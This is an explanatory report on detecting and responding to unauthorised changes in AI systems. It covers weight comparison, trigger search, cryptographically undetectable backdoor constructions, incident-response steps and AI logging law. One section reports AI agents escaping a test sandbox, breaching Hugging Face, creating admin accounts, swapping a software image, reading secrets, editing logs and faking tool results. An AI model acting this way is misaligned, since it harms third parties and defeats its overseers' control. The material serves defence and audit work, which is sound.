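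Faults that affect only some requests are also easy to miss. If Anthropic's routing error of 2025 had been equally likely to affect every request to the model, a test of ten requests would have had an 8% chance of including an affected one when the error began, and an 83% chance in the worst hour.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

An auditor who can read the weights and has an earlier copy that everyone trusts can run a much stronger test. Besides comparing digests, the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ and by how much.

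Comparing the stored weights directly works even when changes are too small for outside tests to detect. Chauvin and colleagues measured the total distance that training moved the weights of a model with half a billion weights. One step of ordinary training moved them by 0.000013, and one step of LoRA by about 0.000000004. Smaller movements change the model's answers less, but a direct comparison finds any difference that survives in the stored file.

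The pattern of differences can also suggest how somebody made the change. The LoRA runs altered only the attention layers, which control how the model relates the tokens in a text to one another. LoRA also limited the change to each table of weights to a combination of at most eight independent patterns, whereas ordinary training can use hundreds or thousands. An auditor who finds such a limited change has reason to look for a LoRA job in the training logs, although rounding can make the limit harder to detect.

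None of this shows what the change does. To find out, the auditor can run both copies on the same prompts, perhaps the insurer's stored conversations, and read the answers that differ most. This may expose a new bias against certain claims, but it won't expose a backdoor unless one of the prompts contains the trigger.

The trusted copy needs its own protection, such as a digest that an outside party has held since before the suspected change. If the model has had legitimate training since then, that will have changed its weights too, so the auditor has to repeat the recorded training from the trusted copy and compare the result with the running model.

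### Searching for a trigger

Without a clean copy of the model to compare against, an auditor can search the model for hidden behaviour. The simplest search tries possible triggers one after another. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying every word in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes less than a minute, but trying every three-word sequence takes about 4,000 years. The auditor also has to recognise the bad behaviour when it appears. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. A developer's internal tests might never combine them.

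An auditor who has the model's weights can search for triggers more efficiently. In trigger inversion, a program starts from arbitrary text, calculates which edits would make a suspicious output more likely, applies them and repeats. The auditor usually has to guess what kind of output to look for. Banerjee and Aarne consider both behavioural tests and the analysis of weights significantly underdeveloped.

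There is some encouraging theory about backdoors planted through poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could plant a trigger rule that nobody else could work out. His proof treats the attack as a learning problem:

1. The attacker labels m examples according to a secret rule and trains the model on them.
2. If the attack succeeds, the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from m examples.
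3. A defender who has m labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

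Step 3 is difficult in practice because an auditor seldom has examples of the trigger before an incident. Kaneko says his result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model to decide on loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

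Their first construction works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The firm adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. Someone without the firm's secret key who guessed a 256-bit signature at random would succeed about once in 2^256 attempts.

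Nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the original and altered models disagree, even if they can read the altered model's weights. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, the construction doesn't hide the added component, so someone who inspects the model might notice it.

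The second construction hides the backdoor from inspection as well, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These have one hidden layer, whose weights g_i and offsets b_i are drawn at random and never trained. Only the output weights w_i are trained. The decision on an input x is the sign of

```
w_1 cos(2π(g_1·x + b_1)) + ... + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))
```

Adding a half to the expression inside the inner brackets reverses the sign of the cosine, and adding a whole number leaves it unchanged. The attacker draws the random weights so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every one of these expressions by roughly a whole number plus a half. This reverses the sign of every term, which reverses the decision.

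Even an auditor with all the weights and the training data could not tell the rigged weights from ordinary random numbers without solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Apart from rigging those weights, the attacker can run the approved training code on the approved data.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer. They don't prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, where training changes every layer, and they leave open whether the hidden version would survive further training. They show that the signature version can survive it, because any network can be rebuilt so that the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged.

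The theorems concern someone who has a suspect model and wants to know whether honest training could have produced it. An auditor who also has a trusted earlier copy has an easier problem, because they only have to check whether the two files are identical. If an intruder added the signature component to the insurer's model last week, comparing the files' digests would reveal the change, even though no set of test prompts would.

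The clean copy has to predate the backdoor, though. If the supplier planted the backdoor before the first delivery, every copy the insurer has held contains it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a proof that the supplier ran the approved code on the approved data would not rule out the second construction unless the customer also supplied or verified the random numbers. A record of the random seed is therefore more useful if someone other than the trainer chose the seed.

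### From a test result to a cause

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider is substituting models, and uses a test that catches 70% of substitutions and wrongly flags 5% of honest providers. A positive result raises the estimate to 61%, and a negative one lowers it to 3.4%. The same test would flag a model containing a backdoor with a rare trigger no more often than a clean model, so a negative result would not change the auditor's estimate of the chance of such a backdoor.

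Even when a test correctly detects a change, the change is usually innocent. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and one of the providers told them that it makes changes regularly. Their test can't distinguish a new model from new serving software or identify the person responsible.

The insurer can narrow down the cause by sending one set of prompts straight to the supplier's model, without the insurer's system prompt or filters, and another through the complete claims assistant. If only the assistant's answers change, the cause is probably in the insurer's own prompt, settings, filters or tools. If both sets of answers change, the insurer should ask the supplier first.

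Regular testing also shows roughly when a change happened. If the 02:00 test on 14 March matched the reference and the 03:00 test didn't, the insurer would only need to search one hour of deployment logs, database writes and logins. If it found an entry, it could follow up the account or job number. If it found none, it would know that a change had happened that it couldn't trace through those records.

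## Responding to a suspected change

When the customer's complaint reaches the insurer on 23 March, an engineer could make the obvious repair in a minute by restoring version 31 of the prompt. But if the release tool overwrites the current text, this could destroy the only copy of version 32, and the insurer might never find out which instructions its assistant had followed for nine days.

### An order of work

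Responders can avoid such mistakes by agreeing on an order in advance, although some of the steps overlap in practice:

1. Preserve evidence, including a copy of the altered system.
2. Confirm that something changed and that nobody approved it.
3. Limit the harm.
4. Find the last trustworthy state, the latest version that the organisation can show to be sound.
5. Set the scope: the systems, models and past answers that the change affected.
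6. Identify the cause.
7. Restore the system and check it.
8. Notify the people affected.
9. Correct the process that let the change through.

NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, covers most of these steps, but its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), no longer explains how to carry them out. Nelson and colleagues say the details now change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a single document to cover. When NIST published the previous revision in 2012, most responses took a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

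The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) draws on NIST's guide but keeps a sequence of phases, and it adds advice on prompts, weights and agents' memory.

| Point | Nelson and colleagues | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Outcomes to achieve, grouped under six functions | Phases, from preparation to a review afterwards |
| Evidence | Weigh the cost of keeping it against the chance of prosecution; formal custody procedures are not always necessary | Make forensic copies before containment, including the weights; maintain a chain of custody |
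| Restoring | Check backups for signs of compromise before using them | Roll back to a secure version or retrain from a trusted baseline, then test performance and fairness |
| Lessons | Share them as soon as anyone identifies them | Hold a review within one to two weeks of resolution |

A team restoring a model needs both kinds of check, although a backdoor could still go undetected. NIST's advice on lessons learned is safer, because whoever released one unapproved prompt may be able to release another the next day.

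### Preserving the evidence

Responders should first save the evidence most likely to disappear. At the insurer, an engineer would save the text that the servers are sending to the model, the settings, the filters, the search index and the weights in memory, and then the records of releases, logins and database writes. If the outside auditor holds a digest of each copy, the insurer can show later that nobody has edited the copies.

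A change like Eclypsium's exists only in memory. A restart reloads the clean weights from disk, which repairs the model but erases the evidence. To restore service and keep the evidence, responders can build new servers from the reference state, send customers to those, and leave an altered server running with no outside connections.

Some standard containment measures destroy evidence. For a system that remembers earlier conversations, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. This stops a planted instruction from affecting later sessions, but it removes the record of how the instruction got there, so responders should copy the memory first.

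The framework also advises keeping the model's original replies, because a model generally doesn't give exactly the same reply twice. The insurer can put a customer's question to a preserved copy of version 32, the altered assistant, to learn what kind of answer it tended to give, but only the stored conversation shows what the customer read. If the insurer deletes conversations after 30 days, the first affected ones will disappear on 13 April unless somebody suspends the deletion.

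Nelson and colleagues recommend recording the responders' own actions too and restricting access to those records. Without these records, an investigator may later mistake a responder's login or configuration change for the intruder's.

With good records, responders can confirm a suspected change by reconciliation in minutes. If a behavioural test is the only evidence, they should repeat it and ask the supplier about recent updates before assuming an attack.

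### A channel the suspect cannot read

Responders usually coordinate through the company's chat, email and ticketing systems, which the person or program under suspicion may be able to read. According to his colleagues, ByteDance's former intern attended the team's debugging meetings. An intruder with a staff login or an AI agent with access to internal documents could also follow an investigation.

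A suspect with access to the responders' messages or monitoring tools could learn what they plan to examine next and delete it, or behave normally until they stop looking. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and, according to OpenAI's technical report, obtained every type of access token for the staff's messaging platform. A week later, agents inside OpenAI's own systems read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. The report doesn't mention agents reading investigators' messages.

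Investigators need accounts, devices and storage that don't depend on the company's ordinary logins. They should keep AI note-takers out of their meetings, because the notes may end up somewhere that other agents can search. Secrecy can slow the investigation, since the engineer who could explain an odd change in a minute may not know that anybody is asking. Investigators can reduce this delay by asking narrow questions without giving the reason.

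### Limiting the harm

Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and watching the attacker for longer to gather evidence. They warn that deliberate delay can let the attacker reach other systems, and advise consulting lawyers before delaying. The insurer has little reason to wait, because every hour exposes about 167 more conversations to the altered prompt. Pausing a suspicious training run, by contrast, harms no customers, and it preserves the evidence if the software saves the full state first.

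When the insurer goes back to version 31, it should suspend the `deploy-claims` account at the same time, because the account could otherwise still release version 33. It should also decide in advance who may take the assistant offline. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for that decision, engineers carry it out, and the legal team gives advice.

### Finding the last trustworthy state

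The version just before the discovered change may not be sound, because the same person may have made an earlier change that nobody has found. Responders can trust a version if someone with authority approved it, its digest matches a copy that the suspect couldn't have altered, and it predates the suspect's earliest possible access. Version 31 of the insurer's prompt meets the first two conditions, and the login records may show whether it meets the third. That night's update to the search index has a valid approval, but the update came only 40 minutes before the unapproved prompt, so a reviewer should read the index's contents again.

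A clean earlier version of a trained model may no longer exist. Suppose a team trains its model a little further every month and keeps the three most recent checkpoints. In June it discovers that a poisoned file has been in the training data since February. The April, May and June checkpoints all descend from February's, and the team has already deleted the clean one from January. A delay of several months is plausible. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out that poisoning may precede the first odd behaviour by weeks or months.

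The team can retrain from the supplier's original model without the poisoned file. If the original is also suspect, the team has to use a different model, keep the service offline, or have a person check every answer. Keeping a few old checkpoints is much cheaper. For a 140-gigabyte model, one checkpoint per quarter for two years takes up about 1.1 terabytes.

### Setting the scope

Responders also have to look for the same intruder on other systems. Nelson and colleagues recommend searching other likely targets as well as the systems known to be affected, because an incident can otherwise continue unnoticed. The insurer should check every deployment that `deploy-claims` can reach.

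An AI system's outputs can carry a fault into other systems. Teams use models' answers to train other models, and assistants write summaries into files that later searches retrieve. The responders can follow these links through the audit trail:

```
affected = { the altered system }
repeat:
    add every model, dataset, index or file
    made from anything already in "affected"
until a pass adds nothing new
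```

For example, if the insurer's data team had collected conversations on 20 March to train the next claims model, the dataset and any model trained on it would be on the list. Being on the list is only a reason to investigate. The new model may not have learned the fault, but testing may not show whether it did, because traits can pass between related models through text that looks harmless. The Coalition for Secure AI considers it essential to track which users' inputs enter training data, and the same record should cover the model's replies.

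Past answers may need review even if nobody stole any data. Legal 500 notes that a poisoned model can make flawed decisions about thousands of people without compromising any records. Those affected include any customer who decided not to claim because of the assistant's advice, although no claims file shows it.

### The cause, and suppliers' help with finding it

Responders need to know who made the change, how they were able to make it, and why nothing stopped them. The insurer's first lead is release job 7716. Even if the insurer identifies the person behind the job, it still has to explain why its gateway released a prompt without an approval.

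If the evidence suggests that the supplier's model was changed, the insurer depends on the supplier's cooperation. Legal 500 warns that contracts may not cover help with forensic investigations. A useful contract would require the supplier to keep the altered version and its change records, report which version served which requests, and answer within a fixed number of hours. It could also let an independent examiner read records that the supplier won't show a customer. The insurer also has to keep its own records, because under the Coalition for Secure AI's division of duties, suppliers secure the model and its servers while customers manage prompts, filters and incident detection.

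### Restoring, notifying and correcting

Nelson and colleagues recommend checking a restored system for signs of compromise and fixing the root cause before the system goes back into use. Responders should also replace any password or key that the intruder could have read, and monitor the system more closely for a while.

Notification often has to begin before the investigation ends, and many laws set deadlines for it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, is a good example. It listed what the company knew the intruder had reached, said the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face published it four days before learning who the attacker was.

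The last step is to change the process, which for the insurer means blocking unapproved prompts and checking the running one every hour.

### The insurer's response, and 36,000 conversations

Suppose the preserved text of version 32 contains one new line, which instructs the assistant to discourage claims for storm damage. The response might go like this:

| Time after the complaint | Event |
|---|---|
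| 15 minutes | The incident lead opens a separate channel and suspends the deletion of logs and conversations |
| 45 minutes | Engineers finish copying the running system; the outside auditor receives the digests |
| 1 hour | The prompt's digest matches the entry for 14 March, which has no approval |
| 1 hour 15 minutes | New servers with version 31 take over, and the insurer suspends `deploy-claims` |
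| 4 hours | The auditor's copy of the log confirms the approved digest of version 31 |
| 8 hours | Staff list the affected conversations and withdraw a training dataset that includes some of them |
| Day 2 | Release records show that a script's access token started job 7716, but not who used the token |
| Day 3 | The insurer contacts the first customers |
| Day 7 | The gateway begins refusing unapproved prompts |

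The hour and a quarter before the switch adds about 200 conversations to the 36,000, a small price for keeping the evidence.

Reading all 36,000 at four minutes each would take 2,400 hours. The insurer can start where a wrong answer is most likely to have cost a customer money:

```
priority = chance that the answer was wrong x likely loss to the customer
```

| Group | Conversations | Chance of a wrong answer | Likely loss | Priority | Hours to read |
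|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage, no claim followed | 600 | 50% | $4,000 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Storm damage, claim followed | 1,200 | 50% | $200 | 100 | 80 |
| Other damage to property | 6,000 | 2% | $2,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Everything else | 28,200 | 0.5% | $100 | 0.5 | 1,880 |

The chances and losses are guesses at first, but reviewers can correct them after reading 50 conversations from each group. Within a group, customers with the closest deadlines for claiming should come first.

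A team of four could read the two storm groups in under a week. For the third group, software could put each customer's question several times to isolated copies of both versions, and reviewers could read the conversations where the answers differed most. If a model helps with the sorting, it should not be the model under investigation.

For the last group, reviewers can read a random sample of 300, which takes 20 hours. If they find no wrong answers, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the group contains wrong answers. That could still mean about 280 customers, so the insurer should also send a short notice to everyone who used the assistant during the nine days, explaining how to ask for a review.

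### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring two models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, includes a timeline that shows how often staff noticed part of the problem.

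| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The report describes no wider response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity | Staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a server fails, staff find unauthorised administrator-level changes | They take the server offline, keep its storage and revoke the agents' credentials; tests resume on 7 July |
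| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence links the agents to Hugging Face's intrusion | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and the public the next day |

Agents gained administrator rights on 26 June, and staff discovered this almost nine days later. The agents first accessed Hugging Face's confidential data nine days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the internal team's observation in May. The bigger failure was therefore in escalation. Several people had seen parts of the problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which Metz and Stone also quote in *OpenAI says it could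 have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

The agents altered OpenAI's systems. They created administrator accounts, installed add-ons and changed the configuration of the server that supplied software packages to the test environment. They also replaced a trusted software image in that server's store with one of their own under the same name, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other job used the replacement. Requesting the image by its digest instead of its name would have exposed the swap. On 19 July, in the hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or its products.

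The response in early July shows the risk of restoring too soon. Staff repaired the flaw they had found and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, but two days later agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents running on another model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator rights.

From 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down every job that used the main model's family, but on 29 July they found one more checkpoint still running. OpenAI also stopped training and using models derived from the main one, and moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, which kept them available as evidence.

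Records from OpenAI and Hugging Face together linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and its investigators had independently found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside code-running service, according to the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, but that count includes only the actions it could recover.

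OpenAI has since introduced a rule that addresses the decision of 27 June. If its staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this judgement with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in a future incident.

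### How outsiders checked the findings

OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. It also invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

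The first transcripts OpenAI supplied were badly incomplete. The researchers drew 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could initially identify the agent behind only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for use of the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. Any investigator who receives records selected by the organisation under investigation can use the same check.

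The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Resets of the agents' working environments had also erased some activity, and METR puts the final coverage at a little over 90%.

The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. Many edited logs they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded. But about 7% of the transcripts contain false tool results that agents had produced as experiments. METR found only small and obvious cases but can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

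METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators influenced some editing decisions.

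Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

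OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public account of what the agents changed inside OpenAI therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough supervision (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). The case could bring out records that METR was not allowed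 to examine.

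## What laws and standards require

When the insurer contacts its first customers on day 3, it also has to work out whether it must tell a regulator. As of December 2026, AI-specific laws would probably not require the insurer to report the change, and they did not require it to keep the log that revealed it. The European Union has postponed its logging rules, and the American state laws cover only developers of models trained with the most computing power. The clearest instructions to record prompt changes are in voluntary standards.

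### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, which develop an AI system (or have one developed) and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Its logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

No organisation has to meet these duties yet. An amendment signed on 8 July 2026 delayed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendment, published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, did not change the wording of the logging articles.

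Once Article 12 applies, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs mainly serve to monitor the system's operation, but they must also help identify situations that may result in a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

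An unapproved prompt could meet that definition, while a slightly shorter reply limit probably wouldn't. Since nobody can tell which changes are substantial without examining them, a cautious provider would log them all. But Article 12 doesn't require entries to name who made or approved a change. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record, for each use of the system, when it started and ended, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

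Engineers can read Article 12 more broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide links it to experiment tracking, dataset versions and run identifiers, which would let an auditor trace a model back to its training. But the article doesn't require any protection against later edits to the log. Ojewale and colleagues identified a gap between official calls for traceability and concrete, tamper-evident logging, and the amendment does nothing to close it.

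Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a company that uses a hosted model doesn't have to obtain its supplier's logs. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. The six-month minimum is shorter than the two years suggested earlier on security grounds.

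Other parts of the Act deal with changes more directly. Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications. Their technical documentation must describe the relevant changes they make over the system's life, and Article 18 requires them to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. These duties will be more useful to an auditor than Article 12, but they concern changes the provider knows about, so faithfully kept documentation could still omit an intruder's edit.

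Change records may also be needed to show whether the rules apply. A system on the market before the start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider that relies on the exemption will need to show what the design was on the start date and what has changed since, which is a good reason to start keeping records now.

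The insurer's claims assistant handles conversations about storm damage, so it would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets these limits, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

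- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this article took effect, which is formally correct because the amendment postponed other chapters. In practice nobody has to report under it yet. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of answers from the Commission about the proposed amendment, explains why. Until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so no company is subject to duties that depend on that label. The final amendment postpones the classification rules in the same way.

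Under the EU AI Act, an unauthorised change counts as a serious incident only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A provider that found a backdoor before anyone used it would have nothing to report under Article 73. The reporting deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that took nine months to notice a harmful change would get the same 15 days as one that noticed within minutes.

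Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Building clean servers and preserving the altered ones, as the insurer did, fits this rule much better than overwriting the prompt.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting duty passes to the deployer. The Commission's draft guidance would treat a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

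The 2026 amendment makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for some systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Reports about high-risk systems in this group will go to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The Office can already order the companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to assess their compliance. It has five years from an infringement to use its powers, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so a company may lawfully have deleted its logs before the Office orders it to keep them.

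### General-purpose models

Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the article on fining them on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which covers the most capable models, must document serious incidents, report them without undue delay and protect the models against cyberattack.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a first report soon after learning that their model was involved in a serious incident. The deadline is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code gives stolen weights and cyberattacks as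 examples of a cybersecurity breach, and an intrusion that altered the weights could also qualify, even if nobody was hurt.

Signatories to the code commit to keeping incident records for at least five years, maintaining security measures against insiders as well as outside attackers, and updating their safety reports when a change to the model undermines the reports' conclusions. The commitment to update reports covers changes the developer knows about, but the code doesn't require a tamper-evident log of every change to weights, prompts and filters.

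### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says this duty applies to large developers, but the California Legislature's digest refers to frontier developers in general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

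The relevant part of the law's definition covers unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" (Mayer Brown, 2025). It would not apply if a developer discovered that an intruder had planted a backdoor but nobody had yet been hurt. It also does not cover prompts, filters or tools, so an incident like the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would fall outside it even if someone had been injured.

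Other parts of the definition could still apply. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI agent that falsified its developer's logs might qualify even if nobody was injured.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't require an audit trail for this purpose or set a retention period. But to establish that modified weights led to an injury, a developer would need to know which version of the model handled each request.

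Outsiders will learn little from the reports, which the law exempts from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services publishes only an anonymised yearly summary.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. The amended act follows California's law closely, so California's limit on modified weights should apply in New York too.

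### Financial regulation

If the insurer operates in the EU, its strictest duties come from financial law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers most banks and insurers. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their information systems in a controlled way. It makes no exception for AI, so the insurer would struggle to justify excluding a system prompt that determines what customers hear about their claims.

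DORA therefore covers the unapproved release whether or not version 32 harmed anyone. Its detailed rules also require firms to protect logs against tampering and deletion. A firm must notify its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Whether nine days of bad advice would count as major depends on thresholds such as the number of customers affected and the cost.

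### Published standards

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, has since developed it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Under both documents, developers should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration that affects how the system works. They should also publish digests of the model components they share, and record where and when they obtained public training data. Organisations that operate a system should log what the system and its users do. Neither document sets a retention period or specifies what a log entry must contain, so an entry reading "prompt updated (v32) OK" might satisfy the provision on prompts.

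NIST's catalogue of safeguards, SP 800-53, is mandatory for most US federal systems and optional for everyone else. Its audit controls cover which events to log, what each record contains and how to protect the records. A separate control requires organisations to review proposed configuration changes, document their decisions and keep records of the changes they implement. Agencies apply this control to moderate-impact and high-impact systems, whose failure would do serious or severe damage. The catalogue leaves each organisation to set its own retention period and deadline for reporting incidents.

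For high-impact systems, NIST requires organisations to protect the integrity of audit records cryptographically and to store them on a separate system from the one being audited. A hash chain with signed entries, stored on another machine, would be one way to meet both requirements. Lower-impact systems still need protection against unauthorised changes to their logs, but access controls can be enough.

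ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified against it. One of its controls requires an organisation to decide at which stages of a system's life it will log events, and to log them at least while the system is in use. An organisation could meet this minimum with logs of conversations and errors alone. The standard also requires control of planned changes and a plan for telling users about incidents, but it doesn't prescribe a detailed change record. Organisations can exclude a control if they justify the decision, so an auditor should read the list of exclusions as well as the certificate.

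The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released in June by an industry association, comes closest to covering the whole path from training to release. It tells auditors to check that:

- weights and checkpoints are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment"
- documentation describes what changed from the previous version
- the people who approve a model for release have a defined role, and the provider documents their approvals
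- evidence lets an auditor trace every model change
- the provider has some means of detecting unauthorised configuration changes

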